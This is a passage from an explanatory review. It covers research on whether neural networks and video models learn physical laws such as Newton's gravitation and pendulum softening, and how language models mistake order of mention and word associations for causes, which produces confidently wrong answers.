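$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)), \qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

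The first doesn't include distance at all. When they applied the same search to the oracle's predictions, they found Newton's law for every sample.

The network probably doesn't compute these formulas itself. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when the predictions are poor, and that formula may have no physical meaning. The stronger finding is that the network's force predictions followed no common law. The oracle's success shows that the method can find the right law, but the oracle had an easier task because it didn't have to work out the state from a list of positions.

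Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello, and their results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that a transformer represents the board internally. A transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 for respecting state, compared with 0.71 for an untrained network, and 0.62 for distinguishing state, compared with 0.84. When the researchers trained a network further to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board often matched those on the real board. On new tasks, networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves.

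Both findings can be true, because a transformer's activations can contain enough information to reconstruct the board even when the network relies on a coarser grouping of positions to learn something new. The difference matters in practice because networks that scored better on the probe also learned new tasks better, such as telling which player had more pieces on the board.

### How errors build up in a rollout

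Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the design of the orbit experiment had kept the transformer from finding the force law. One problem was that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, like a word. The network starts training with unrelated lists of numbers representing neighboring bins, so it has to learn from examples which positions are close together.

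The network had learned only roughly where each bin lies in space. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the true coordinates from the network's numbers for each bin, the best linear formula had an $R^2$ of 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds of points. Newton's law of gravitation requires the distance between two bodies, which is hard to calculate from such inaccurate coordinates.

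Using the coordinates directly as numbers solves this problem, but it makes errors build up more easily in a rollout. The rolling ball shows why. Its true positions are 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Suppose a network predicts 7.1 instead of 7 and afterward applies the correct rule without any further error:

$$2 \times 7.1 - 5 = 9.2, \qquad 2 \times 9.2 - 7.1 = 11.3$$

Under the rule, the error in position acts as extra velocity, so the ball drifts another 0.1 from its true path at every step. If the network also adds a new error of 0.1 at each step, the ball is 5.5 from its true position after ten steps.

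Liu and colleagues gave their network 50 positions of a planet and had it generate the next 50. The first errors were small, but they grew so quickly that the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off into space. Dividing positions into bins reduces this problem because each prediction must be one of a fixed set of positions, which can remove small errors.

To fix this, they added random noise to the input positions during training but kept the correct next position as the target. The network then learned to predict well from slightly wrong histories like those it receives during a rollout. A moderate amount of noise worked best. Errors still built up with too little, and too much obscured the orbit. With well-chosen noise, predicting coordinates directly gave better forecasts than predicting bins for every amount of training data tested. Without it, bins could do better with a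 lot of data, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues had preferred them.

### Two positions or a hundred

These changes improved the forecasts, but the force law still didn't appear until Liu and colleagues also shortened the network's context, the number of past positions it could use. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give the next position approximately as

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\vec a_t$$

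where $\vec a_t$ is the planet's acceleration, or the force on it divided by its mass. The first two terms are the rule for a rolling ball, and the last adds the pull of the sun. Two positions are therefore enough.

Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for information in the network about the force on the planet and the geometry of its ellipse, such as its length and direction. The table gives approximate $R^2$ values.

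| Context | Force | Ellipse geometry | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

With a long history, the network in effect fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued along it, as Kepler might have done. Liu and colleagues attribute its better forecasts to greater resistance to noise. In the rolling-ball example, if each recorded position has a typical error of 0.1, predicting the next position from the last two gives a typical error of about 0.22. Fitting a straight line through 100 positions averages out much of the noise and reduces the error to about 0.02.

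The network with the more accurate forecasts represented force less precisely, which counts against the view that better prediction leads to the mechanism. Still, the ellipse is exactly right for a planet that nothing else disturbs, and the training data contained only such planets. The two methods would differ if a rocket pushed the planet onto a new orbit. Most of the 100 past positions would lie on the old ellipse, while the rule based on force would need only two positions recorded after the push. Liu and colleagues expect networks that represent force to predict such unfamiliar cases better, but they did not test this.

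Their success with two positions was also due largely to the design. A network that sees only two positions must compute something equivalent to the last term in the equation to predict accurately, so limiting the context nearly guarantees that an accurate network represents the force. The problem was simpler than the original, with a single planet, a fixed sun and one time step. Linear probes show that the network contains information about force, but not that it would apply that information to a new task, which is what the inductive bias probe measures.

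### A lamp in an earthquake

The strongest evidence that video models can learn a law comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*. They started with six large video models already trained on other footage. Each model received a picture of a hanging lamp and a record of how an earthquake moved the ceiling, and had to generate 12 seconds of the lamp's motion. They added a small set of weights to each model and trained those weights on 5,206 simulated videos, using the usual loss for video generation with no term for physics.

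Before this training, none of the models produced a normal swing. Afterward, the best, an open model called Wan, had a typical error of 18.7 mm (less than one pixel) in the lamp's horizontal position on new cases.

To check that the models were not replaying remembered videos, Li and colleagues halved, switched or stopped the earthquake's shaking six seconds into a new case. The lamp's motion up to that moment was the same as in the unedited case, so a model that just continued a familiar swing would miss the effect of the change. Wan accurately followed 60 of 63 edits. Four other models followed between 53 and 63, and the weakest, SANA, followed 27.

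Li and colleagues then looked for three features of a real pendulum. All six models made the lamp swing most strongly when the shaking matched its natural rhythm. Five kept the lamp close to the circular arc that a rigid rod requires. The same five also reproduced a subtler effect, that wide swings take longer than narrow ones:

$$T \approx T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16}\right)$$

where $T_n$ is the period of a very small swing and $\theta_0$ is the widest angle in radians. Increasing the angle from 10° to 60° lengthens the period by 7.1%. This nonlinear effect, called softening, is absent from the simplified pendulum of school physics, whose period is the same at every width. It was barely visible in the training videos, where it amounted to only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement. Most of that came from the 1% of two-second clips in which the lamp swung beyond 45°.

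The researchers turned off the earthquake and gave each model two seconds of a real swing that ended with the lamp at a wide angle. The five successful models had medians between 60% and 132% of the true lengthening of the period. The models might have copied the period from those two seconds, so the researchers substituted a swing whose period did not depend on its width. Most of the lengthening remained, and the small difference faded within six seconds.

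### A known law and a wrong state

The same models did much worse when they received only one frame of the lamp at a wide angle. Two of them, Hunyuan and Helios, left the lamp hanging motionless in the air in all 40 releases from 60°. Only Wan reproduced the longer period, and only in three of four sets of runs with different random starting noise.

A single frame shows the lamp's position but not its velocity. The lamp was supposed to start from rest, but every training video had begun with a resting lamp near its lowest point, so a lamp at rest at 60° was unfamiliar. From 10° and 20°, all six models showed it swinging in at least 78 of 80 releases.

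Hunyuan confidently made an impossible prediction, a motionless lamp, even though it could reproduce the relevant law. When the model was given two seconds of history, the lamp swung with the right kind of period. This supports the explanation that the error came from missing state. Li and colleagues also conclude that a wrong video may come from a wrong state rather than a missing law.

The state can also deteriorate during a rollout. The models generated two seconds at a time, and each new segment started from the last two seconds of their own output. When Li and colleagues replaced that output with frames from the true video, the horizontal error after the first two seconds fell by 61–76%. So most of that error came from the state each segment inherited.

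To find out what Wan's earlier training on other footage had contributed, they trained two smaller models from scratch on the lamp videos. On ordinary cases, their error was only about half of Wan's. Given two seconds of history, both also reproduced the softening, so models can learn it from the lamp videos alone.

The two models trained from scratch failed when a scene looked different from their training videos. Starting from a single frame of a lamp at 45° or 60°, neither could keep the lamp's shape. When three objects hung from the ceiling, both models merged them into one object in the center, where the single lamp had hung in every training video. The six adapted models kept the objects separate. They had also seen only one object per scene in the lamp videos, but they could draw on their earlier training.

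Collisions remained difficult even for Wan. In a further experiment, it learned to animate a block rocking on a shaking floor. A real block loses speed whenever it hits the floor, but in Wan's videos the loss was only 31% of the correct amount. It stayed below half even when the model was given true frames. The compressed form in which Wan handles video preserved the impacts, so the error arose when the model generated the video. Li and colleagues suggest that impacts are harder to learn because they are brief, whereas softening affects every swing.

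These results come from a plain side view against a black background, which the researchers chose to make measurement easy. Wan also animated a lamp in a real photograph with the right timing, although the researchers had trained it only on simulated lamps for these experiments. Its earlier training footage may have included swinging objects, and the experiments don't show how much it had already learned about them.

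### What counts as having learned a law

The four groups of researchers used different standards for having learned a law, and a network can meet one standard while failing another.

| Experiment | Earlier training on other footage | Input | Main test of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls, Kang and colleagues | No | 3 frames | Motion at speeds outside the training range |
| Orbits, Vafa and colleagues | No | A long list of positions | Learning a new task that depends on the state |
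| Orbits, Liu and colleagues | No | 2 or 100 positions | Force readable inside the network |
| Lamp, Li and colleagues | Yes | 1 frame or 2 seconds | Correct response in new cases |

Vafa and colleagues' transformer correctly predicted orbits in solar systems that were not in its training data, so it would pass a test that used only new cases of a familiar task. It failed their test because they expected a network that had learned Newton's law to apply it to tasks other than predicting orbits, and the transformer did not. Their standard matches what people usually mean by understanding a law, but it is stricter than necessary for someone who only wants a correct video.

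For impossible videos, the most relevant standard is whether the output obeys the law when conditions change, but the two tests changed conditions by very different amounts. The softening test used wide swings that were rare in training, so the models had some examples to learn from. The slowest test balls moved at 1 unit, 60% below the slowest in training, so the model had no examples near that speed.

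Li and colleagues also tested lamps with lengths outside the training range, which is a fairer comparison with the ball experiment. A longer lamp swings more slowly, and a model that copied the nearest training example would make the lamp swing as if its length were at the edge of the range. For lengths 14–17% beyond the nearest example, Wan's lamps swung as if their lengths were outside the range in all 36 measurements, with a median error in length of at most 6.3%. The models trained from scratch did this in only 14 to 18 of the 36. The adapted models therefore extrapolated a little, but nobody has shown that they could do so over the distances in the ball experiment.

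### Why the results differ

Earlier training on varied footage is probably an important part of the answer. The lamp models trained from scratch behaved much like those of Kang and colleagues, fitting familiar cases very closely and making unfamiliar ones resemble them. Wan learned from the same lamp videos as the models trained from scratch, so the lamp data can't explain the contrast. But Wan was also much larger, so size could account for some of it.

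The state available to the model explains the motionless lamp but not the reversing ball, because three frames are enough to work out a ball's velocity. But a network may fail to recover information that its input contains. In *RigidBench*, Jain and Wu (2026) used linear probes on a smaller version of Wan while it processed videos of moving objects. The probes recovered an object's position reliably but its velocity only weakly. Removing the position information made the model's predictions much worse, so the model was using it. If the ball model also represented velocity weakly, it could easily have matched a slow ball to an example moving in the wrong direction, but nobody has run this test on that model.

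Lengthening the context had opposite effects in the two experiments that tried it. For the lamp, two seconds of history supplied the velocity, which a single frame lacked. For the planets, two positions already determined the state, and a longer history let the network predict by fitting an ellipse instead. More context therefore helps a network follow a law when it supplies missing information about the state, but context beyond that can let the network predict without the law.

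The experiments suggest that models can both follow physical laws and imitate examples. The same adapted model could respond correctly to an earthquake, which it had never encountered, yet leave a lamp hanging in the air. Models followed the law when their input determined the physical state and their training data covered enough variation. In other cases, their output often resembled something from training, whether or not that was possible in the scene.

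### Current video models

These experiments used models that researchers had built or adapted for the purpose. Benchmarks test models as released to users, but they usually show only that a video is wrong, not why.

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, an early benchmark of this kind, in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They filmed 66 physical events, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, and gave models the beginning of each film to continue. They filmed every event twice and used the difference between the two real films to set the maximum score of 100%. The best model scored 29.5%, and a model's visual realism was unrelated to its score.

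*Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) reports that the highest score on the same benchmark was 62.6 by June 2026. It also introduces stricter scoring, because a single very high result could dominate the original score. Under the new rules, the proprietary model Seedance 2.5 scored 48.07 in tests for *PhysLoop* (2026). Combining it with a language model and a physics simulator raised the score to 52.06.

Models can also avoid physical errors by leaving out the event, since a nearly still video contains little that could be physically wrong. *PhyRubric* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 245 descriptions of everyday events, such as someone turning a switch and a lamp lighting up. Seedance 2.5 produced videos that both followed the description and had at most minor physical flaws in 44.2% of cases, compared with 36.2% for Google's Veo 3.1. On events involving light, the small open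 model Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B had a higher average physics score than Seedance (4.36 out of 5 compared with 3.96), but only 12.5% of its videos also followed the description closely enough, compared with 49% of Seedance's.

Some physical violations are visible only when two objects appear together. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) tests video models with pairs of objects whose motions must have a fixed relation, such as two blocks of different mass that should take the same time to slide down equally steep and rough slopes. A generated video of either block alone can look convincing, since a viewer doesn't know exactly how fast it should slide. Six video models, including Veo 3.1 but not Seedance, scored between 0.15 and 0.42 out of 1 for physical consistency, but all scored about 0.8 for visual quality.

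Larger versions were not always better. Increasing one version of Wan from 5 to 14 billion parameters raised its score from 0.31 to 0.71 on the sliding blocks, but lowered it from 0.07 to 0.02 on tests of momentum. No model scored above 0.08 on momentum. *PVBench* (2026) also reports weak results on collisions, forces and energy, much like the missed impacts of the rocking block. Seedance 2.5 did best overall in that benchmark. It scored 92.2 and 83.3 for matching the request, but only between 30.0 and 55.6 on the four physical measures.

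Jain and Wu tested eight models and found that those whose frames looked most like a simulated reference video tended to make the largest errors in the objects' paths. Every model made its largest errors on a single object in free fall, a simpler scene than any of the collisions. They attribute this to early mistakes that affect most of the later positions. Their measure compares each video with only one reference, so it also counts a different but physically possible motion as an error.

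*Apple-π* (2026) separately tests three abilities: reading the quantities in a scene, identifying the law that applies, and generating motion that obeys it. Seedance 2.0 was the best of five video models, with an overall score of 0.473 out of 1. It scored 0.60 for reproducing the numbers written on the first frame and 0.48 for choosing and filling in the right formula, but only 0.32 for the motion itself. It also did worse when one law had to take over from another, as when a ball rolls down a slope and then flies off the end. An error in the ball's position or velocity at the end of the slope makes its flight path wrong too.

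## Do language models turn order and association into false claims?

A sentence can mention events out of order, as "The street flooded because a pipe had burst" does by mentioning the flood first. A language model that has learned what tends to follow what could mistake either the order of mention or the order of events for cause. It could also get a fact wrong, such as a person's birthplace, because the words in the question often appear with the wrong answer. Errors of this kind need not involve order or cause, so researchers have tested for them separately.

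### Order of mention and order in time

In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2, an open language model, on sentences about 100 invented events with names such as "event5" and "event3". The names meant nothing, so the model could not use causal facts from its earlier training. One version of the training text always named the earlier event first, as in "event5 preceded event3". Another described the same order in time but always named the earlier event second, as in "event3 followed event5".

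The researchers then compared the probabilities the model gave to three statements: that the earlier event caused the later one, that the later one caused the earlier, and that neither caused the other. The table shows how often the model gave the first statement the highest probability.

| Order of mention in training | Test wording "event5 causes event3" | Test wording "event3 is caused by event5" |
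|---|---|---|
| Earlier event first | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| Later event first | 0% | 100% |

The two test wordings mean the same thing, so a model that had inferred a cause would have scored about the same on both. This model favored whichever statement named the events in the same order as its training data.

The model may not have made a causal judgment. Joshi and colleagues measured the probability of the last event name in each statement, given the words before it. After training on "event5 preceded event3", "event3" is a likely word in any sentence that starts with "event5". When they replaced the causal wording with phrases such as "is related to", the model trained with the earlier event first scored 98.14% and 0.92%, almost the same as with the causal wording. It had learned which name follows which.

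In ordinary text, assuming that the first-mentioned event is the cause would be right more often than wrong. Joshi and colleagues searched a large text collection for familiar causal pairs such as smoking and cancer. When both parts of a pair appeared close together, the cause came first about 61% of the time.

Reversing the order of mention in as few as 10% of the training sentences weakened the model's tendency to infer cause from that order. When the order of mention was fully random, the model could learn only from the order in time. It then tended to conclude that the earlier event had caused the later one, an error called the post hoc fallacy. Given a choice between "caused" and "did not cause", the 7-billion-parameter model chose "caused" in 71% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, made the error more often.

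The conclusion was unsupported rather than false. Every test pair came from the hidden diagram of causes behind the invented events, so the earlier event really was a cause, but the training sentences gave no evidence of it. The model also used time correctly in about 77% of cases, when it favored the statement that the later event did not cause the earlier one.

Joshi and colleagues removed the fallacy by adding sentences that stated which events did or did not cause others. For pairs without such a sentence, the model then mostly answered that neither event caused the other. The order of the events does not support that answer either, so the added sentences seem to have changed the model's default answer more than its reasoning.

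### Stories told backward

In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that the order in which a story presented events affected language models' answers, even when the story stated the causes outright. They had language models write roughly 2,500 short stories, each based on a chain of causes. Some stories went from cause to effect. Others went backward, like one in which a charity fundraiser succeeded because of a wine tasting, which took place because of an art exhibition. Readers who did not know the underlying chains worked out the right order in 98% of a sample of 100 stories.

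GPT-4o did very well on the forward stories. On the backward stories, which mention effects before their causes, it often named the event mentioned earlier as the cause, and its accuracy fell further as the stories got longer. Asking it to reason step by step or showing it worked examples did not help much.

Yamin and colleagues had more success when they asked GPT-4o to write out the whole chain of causes, then read the answers off that chain without consulting the model again. Accuracy on backward stories rose to match accuracy on forward ones. The improvement disappeared when they asked the model the questions and gave it both the chain and the original story. GPT-4o could therefore extract the right order from a backward story, but it did not rely on that order when answering questions directly.

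*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) reports the same weakness in some other models, mainly where the text only implied the cause.

### Drugs that do nothing and mirrors that bring bad luck

Psychologists have a standard test of whether people see causes that are not there. Suppose 40 of 100 patients who took a pill recovered, and so did 40 of 100 who did not. The recovery rate is 40% either way, so the records give no reason to think the pill works. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 sets of records like these, each covering 20 to 100 patients, and asked the models to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

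The correct rating was always 0. GPT-4o-mini never gave it and averaged about 76. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave it 4.6% of the time and averaged about 41, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gave it 20.5% of the time and averaged about 33. The models rated treatments with invented names no lower than real ones, so the reputation of known drugs can't explain the ratings.

The test probably exaggerates the problem. The only correct answer was at the end of the scale, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme numbers. The test also included no lists in which the treatment worked, so it is hard to know what a rating of 40 means.

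*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, included a task closer to everyday use, in which the same three models wrote news headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about meaningless correlations. GPT-4o-mini claimed or suggested a cause in 35.4% of its headlines, Gemini in 28.9% and Claude in 17.5%. One headline read "How Clean Air in Hilo is Driving Your Craving for Avocado Toast". For comparison, the researchers cite a rate of 22% in press releases written by people.

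The 2024 study also tested cases in which the supposed effect came first. Each prompt stated a superstition, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and added two people's stories. In one story the bad luck began before the mirror broke, and in the other it had a more plausible cause. The models then rated how likely the outcome was, given the supposed cause. GPT-4o-mini's ratings averaged 57, Claude's 27 and Gemini's 14.

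These ratings are weak evidence that the models ignored time. Each prompt combined the reversed order with a rival explanation, so nobody can separate their effects. The question also asked about the chance of bad luck after a mirror breaks. People have bad luck whether or not they break mirrors, so even someone who thinks mirrors have no effect could reasonably answer above 0.

### What newer models do

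*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) separated time from other clues more cleanly. People and models rated how strongly events were connected in two suggestive scenarios, one about a surge of emails and a promotion decision, the other about visits by business owners and a rise in prices. The scale ran from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". People averaged 4.34, GPT-4o 5.89, GPT-5 5.54 and GPT-5.2 6.24.

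When the researchers changed the scenarios so that the promotion or pricing decision came first, the average rating fell to 2.55 for GPT-5.2 and 2.60 for GPT-4o, so the older model also used the order of events when the text made it clear. GPT-5.2 did no better in the ambiguous version, where it rated the connection higher than GPT-4o did. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the ratings, but the models' average was still 11% above people's.

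There were only two scenarios, and treating "uncertain" as the correct answer is a judgment, since someone could reasonably suspect a connection between owners' meetings and higher prices. Still, GPT-5.2's 6.24 was close to the 6.98 it gave when the text supplied direct evidence of a connection, which suggests that it treated a hint as almost equally strong evidence.

Another of their tests shows how hard it can be to tell an illusion from a sensible choice. Participants read 18 good and 8 bad reports about one group, and 9 good and 4 bad reports about another, then chose a teammate from one of them. The proportions of good reports are equal, but GPT-5.2 chose the smaller group only 12% of the time. Slightly favoring the larger group is defensible, because a cautious estimate that adds one imaginary good report and one bad one to each group gives 67.9% (19/28) for the larger group and 66.7%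 (10/15) for the smaller. The researchers then changed the larger group's reports to 16 good and 8 bad, which makes the smaller group better by either calculation. GPT-5.2 still chose the smaller group only 31% of the time.

Models that write out their reasoning can also follow a process accurately but struggle to identify what caused an outcome. *TempoBench* (2025) tests both skills on artificial systems with exactly specified rules. DeepSeek-R1 got 96.0% of steps right when simulating a system forward, but scored 32.1% when working out what had caused an observed outcome.

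Language models may find too many causes partly because of how people write. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that text often marks causes with words such as "therefore", while writers seldom mention that two events are unrelated. But it also reports that Qwen models often make the opposite mistake and do not name a cause even when the text gives enough evidence.

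A model can use the order of events only if it can recover that order from the text. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) asked five models to give the time relation between every pair of events in 360 stories. In about 24% of the before-and-after pairs, the text put the later event first. Among the pairs for which GPT-6-Luna gave a usable answer, it was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 62.0% for a rule that always answers "before". The models did worst on flashbacks, where both the story and the list of events put the later event first.

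The newer experiments show that models can use the order of events when a text makes that order clear. But flashbacks still cause errors, and models infer too much from a suggestive sequence. None of these experiments repeats the one by Joshi and colleagues, in which the models learned new facts from one-sided text. A newer model might still learn the same error from such text.

### Yellow and the school bus

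The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives the example of a language model that links liking yellow with driving a school bus. American school buses are yellow, so the words "yellow" and "school bus" often appear together. The model turns this association between words into a claim about a person, though the association is no reason to think that people who like yellow are more likely to drive a school bus.

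Other associations are true of people as well as words. Someone whose surname ends in "-kov" is more likely than most people to have been born in Russia, although many were not. To study what happens when a model learns such associations, Wang and colleagues invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes, including a birth city, a university and an employer. With probability $\rho$, an attribute took the value linked to the person's surname. Otherwise its value was random.

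Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities. If $\rho$ is 0, the surname is no help, and a model asked about someone it has never read about should give each city a probability of 1%. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the city linked to the surname has a probability of

$$0.9 + 0.1 \times \frac{1}{100} = 0.901$$

A model that names this city with 90% confidence is well calibrated, but it will be just as confident when it gives the wrong answer for the one person in ten born elsewhere.

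This makes false answers hard to detect. Wang and colleagues tested several detectors, some based on the model's probabilities and others on its internal numbers. They scored each by the chance that it would rate a false answer more doubtful than a true one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Some detectors worked well when $\rho$ was 0, but their performance fell sharply as $\rho$ rose, and at 0.9 most were no longer useful. The same happened when the researchers taught the invented facts to SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model already trained on ordinary text.

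They also tried to teach models to say "I don't know" about people absent from the training text. Stronger associations made the models less likely to refuse when they should have. The models also recalled fewer facts about people who were in that text. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters solved neither problem.

### Associations in real questions

Nobody can set $\rho$ for real text, so Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of associations from Wikipedia. For each question in SimpleQA, they collected ten answers from a model and took the most common one. They then measured how often the people, places and things in the question and answer appeared in the same articles:

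$$J = \frac{\text{articles that mention both}}{\text{articles that mention either}}$$

If 100 articles mention a scientist, 50 mention a university and 30 mention both, then $J$ is 30/120, or 0.25.

They sorted the answers into five groups by this figure. In groups with more overlap, models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often. For two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, they could also test detectors that use internal signals. Every detector did worse as overlap increased, and in the highest group most were barely better than chance.

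Wang and colleagues conclude that strong associations make models "more confidently wrong". The confidence ratings do not fully establish this, because they cover the models' answers in general, not just the wrong ones. True answers also tend to appear in the same articles as the subject of the question, so some of the extra confidence could reflect knowledge. The detectors' failure is better evidence, since a detector has to separate wrong answers from right ones. If confidence had risen only for the right answers, detection would have become easier.

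The researchers also give a mathematical reason to expect the problem. In their simplified model, inputs in one region have the label +1 or −1 with a probability of 99%, depending on where they lie, and inputs in another region have random labels. The best prediction in a region that is 99% positive is

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1) = 0.98$$

and the best prediction in the random region is 0. A detector that rejects predictions close to 0 will catch guesses in the random region. It will miss every error in the regions with strong associations. Wang and colleagues proved that certain methods that generalize well approach these predictions as their training data grow, even if they also memorize every training example. A method that only memorized would make unfamiliar inputs easy to detect, but it would be useless for predicting anything new.

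The theorem applies to a family of methods that resemble very wide neural networks, but not directly to commercial language models. In its example, confident predictions are right 99% of the time, and the confident errors come from following a rule that usually works.

### When one association outweighs another

In the surname experiments, a single clue points to the answer. Most prompts contain many clues, and *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* proposes a way to add them up. Its basic unit is the subsequence, a set of tokens that appear in a given order but may have other words between them. The association between a subsequence $s$ in the prompt and some text $o$ in the answer is

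$$\Psi(o, s) = \log \frac{P(o \text{ in answer} \mid s \text{ in prompt})}{P(o \text{ in answer})}$$

A positive value means the subsequence makes the text more likely. If the subsequences act independently, their associations can be added together, which is the same as multiplying their effects on the probability.

The researchers prompted Olmo-7B for a successful singer born in New York whose name starts with "El". The model answered Elton John, who was born in England, although Elvis Crespo fits the description. Suppose both names are equally likely at first. If "successful singer" and "El" together make Elton John 100 times more likely, while "born in New York" makes Elvis Crespo 30 times more likely, the false answer becomes more likely than the true one. Adding the sentence "he never watched the Lion King" raised the probability of Elton John further. The sentence gives no evidence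 that the singer is Elton John, but he wrote songs for that film, so its words often appear with his name.

Training tends to favor common associations. In a simplified transformer, the researchers showed that the push to correct an association is at most proportional to

$$P(s) \times |\text{model's probability of } o - \text{true probability of } o|$$

where both probabilities are averages over texts that contain $s$. Suppose one subsequence appears in 1% of training texts and the model's probability is off by 0.1. Another appears in 0.001% of texts and the model is off by 0.9. The limit on the first correction is about 110 times the limit on the second, although the second error is much larger. A rare fact can therefore stay wrong long after the model has learned the common pattern that competes with it.

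The account distinguishes two kinds of false answer. The model is confidently wrong when a false association is much stronger than the correct one. When both associations are weak, the answer depends on chance, and the researchers place unfamiliar inputs and facts that appear only once in training in this second group.

### Testing a trigger in new surroundings

To find the words responsible for a false answer, the researchers change the prompt and see whether the answer survives. Their method has three steps:

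1. Make 512 versions of the prompt, replacing random tokens with similar ones, such as "born" with "married".
2. Search for the subsequence that is most strongly associated with the false answer across these versions.
3. Put that subsequence into new prompts, filling the gaps with random tokens or with text from other language models, and count how often the false answer returns.

Other methods usually score each word's importance within the original prompt. A word that matters there may have no effect when the words around it change, so the third step is a stricter test. It is also an intervention, because the researchers set the surrounding words themselves.

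In one example, someone asked GPT-4o to summarize a scientific paper and gave only its web address. The model described a different, much better-known paper about a training method called Adam. The researchers kept a few fragments of the address and replaced the rest of the prompt, once with gibberish and once with a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon. GPT-4o named the Adam paper both times.

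They compared their method with others on false answers about topics such as biographies, references and software packages. With half of each prompt's tokens kept, the triggers their method found brought back the false answer 46.5% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 19.8% for the best competing method. For Olmo-7B the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%. Even with their method, the false answer did not return in more than half of the trials, so the rest of the prompt often matters too.

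Olmo's training text is public, so the researchers could check where the associations came from. They counted how often the false answer appeared in documents that contained its trigger. The more often it did, the more reliably the trigger reproduced the false answer, with a correlation of 0.72. This fits the idea that the model learned the association from this text, although a correlation alone doesn't prove it.

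### Why penalties would not remove every false association

Kalai and colleagues argue that a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" encourages a model to answer. Such scoring does not determine which answer the model gives, but associations can. They can also explain why some false answers stay the same across attempts while others vary. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

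In Kalai and colleagues' two-answer check on SimpleQA, about two thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers varied between attempts and about one third were the same both times. This gives a rough idea of how common each pattern is. A strong false association would produce a repeated answer, but so would a mistake in the training text or a question with only a few plausible answers.

Changing the score would help less with associations that are usually right. In the surname example with $\rho$ at 0.9, the model's guess is right about 90% of the time, so guessing raises its expected score as long as a wrong answer loses less than about 9 points. A model with perfect judgment would therefore keep answering under most scoring rules, and would give a false birthplace for one person in ten. Stating the confidence, or saying that the answer is based on the surname, would be more honest than a bare assertion,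 but the model still could not identify the exceptions.

The two explanations would conflict if either scoring or associations were claimed to be the only cause of hallucinations. In the refusal experiments by Wang and colleagues, models trained on examples of "I don't know" still gave false answers when associations were strong, which counts against scoring as the only cause. The experiments did not penalize errors, so they don't show how well a penalty would work. GPT-5's varying answers count against associations as the only cause, because a single dominant association would have produced the same answer each time.

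### Whether a wrong fact is a causal error

"Spurious causal inference" is an accurate name for some of these errors. A headline that clean air drives a craving for avocado toast is a causal claim, and so is a rating of 76 for a drug that has no effect. Mai and colleagues point out that in such cases all the statements in the input can be true even though the connection between them is false.

"Misleading association" is a better description of both the wrong birthplace and the school bus error. "She was born in Moscow" is not a causal claim, and a model can produce it without representing her surname as the cause of anything. Surname and birthplace are correlated largely because both depend on where the person's family lived. Predicting one from the other is ordinary statistical inference, which goes wrong when the person is an exception. The link between yellow and school buses is even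 weaker, since it may hold only between the words.

The difference between a clue and a cause matters when someone changes the clue. Suppose a woman born in Leeds marries and takes the surname Petrov. Her birthplace stays the same, but a model that relies on surnames may now place it in Russia. The model would be treating a name she chose as evidence of her birthplace, which is the same mistake as forecasting a storm after someone has pushed the barometer's needle down.
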